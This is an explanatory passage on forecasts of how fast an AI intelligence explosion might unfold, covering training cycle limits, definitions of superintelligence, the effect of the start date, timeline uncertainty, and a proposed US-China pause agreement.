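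The minimum length of a cycle matters most when returns are high. In the top row, the tenth doubling takes about five days. If every doubling needed at least two months for training, all ten would take nearly 23 months instead of 13. In the bottom row, each doubling already takes longer than two months, so the minimum would make no difference. This fits the August 2026 revision, in which adding training time mainly reduced the chance of very fast takeoffs.

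The length of the transition also depends on the chosen end point. The AI Futures Project counts an AI as superintelligent when its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. If the median professional scores 100 and the best human 150, superintelligence begins at 250. An AI that improved by 50 points a year would get there two years after matching the best human. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes a possible outcome in which 30,000 expert-level AIs become 30 million superintelligent researchers whose lead is about three times the gap between a top and a median expert. Reaching that level, a score of about 300, would take another year. A higher end point adds little time when the curve is steep, as in the top row of the table, but in the bottom row, going from 32 to 1,000 times as fast takes another six years.

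Forecasters disagree about how the starting date affects speed. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, takeoff is usually faster when it starts early, because the same assumptions speed up progress before and after AI takes over programming. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more sharply than in *AI 2027*, compared with 17% of all simulations. Kokotajlo suspects that a late start could bring an even faster takeoff, because the hardware overhang would be larger.

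The starting date is very uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter describes how quickly AI learns to do longer tasks, not how fast takeoff would be. But if Kokotajlo is right about accumulated hardware, 21 more years of chip production could make takeoff much shorter.

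Most of these figures also apply only if nobody deliberately slows the process. Davidson expects less than a year between human-level AI and superintelligence unless people choose to go slower, and the AI Futures Project now states that its forecasts assume development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. Its proposal *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an agreement between the United States and China to spread the transition over about a decade, with a pause once AI matches top human experts.

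Such a pause could make a later takeoff faster. In a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo says if the agreement collapsed, developers might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped. The proposal would therefore require countries to destroy data centres built after the agreement if it broke down.
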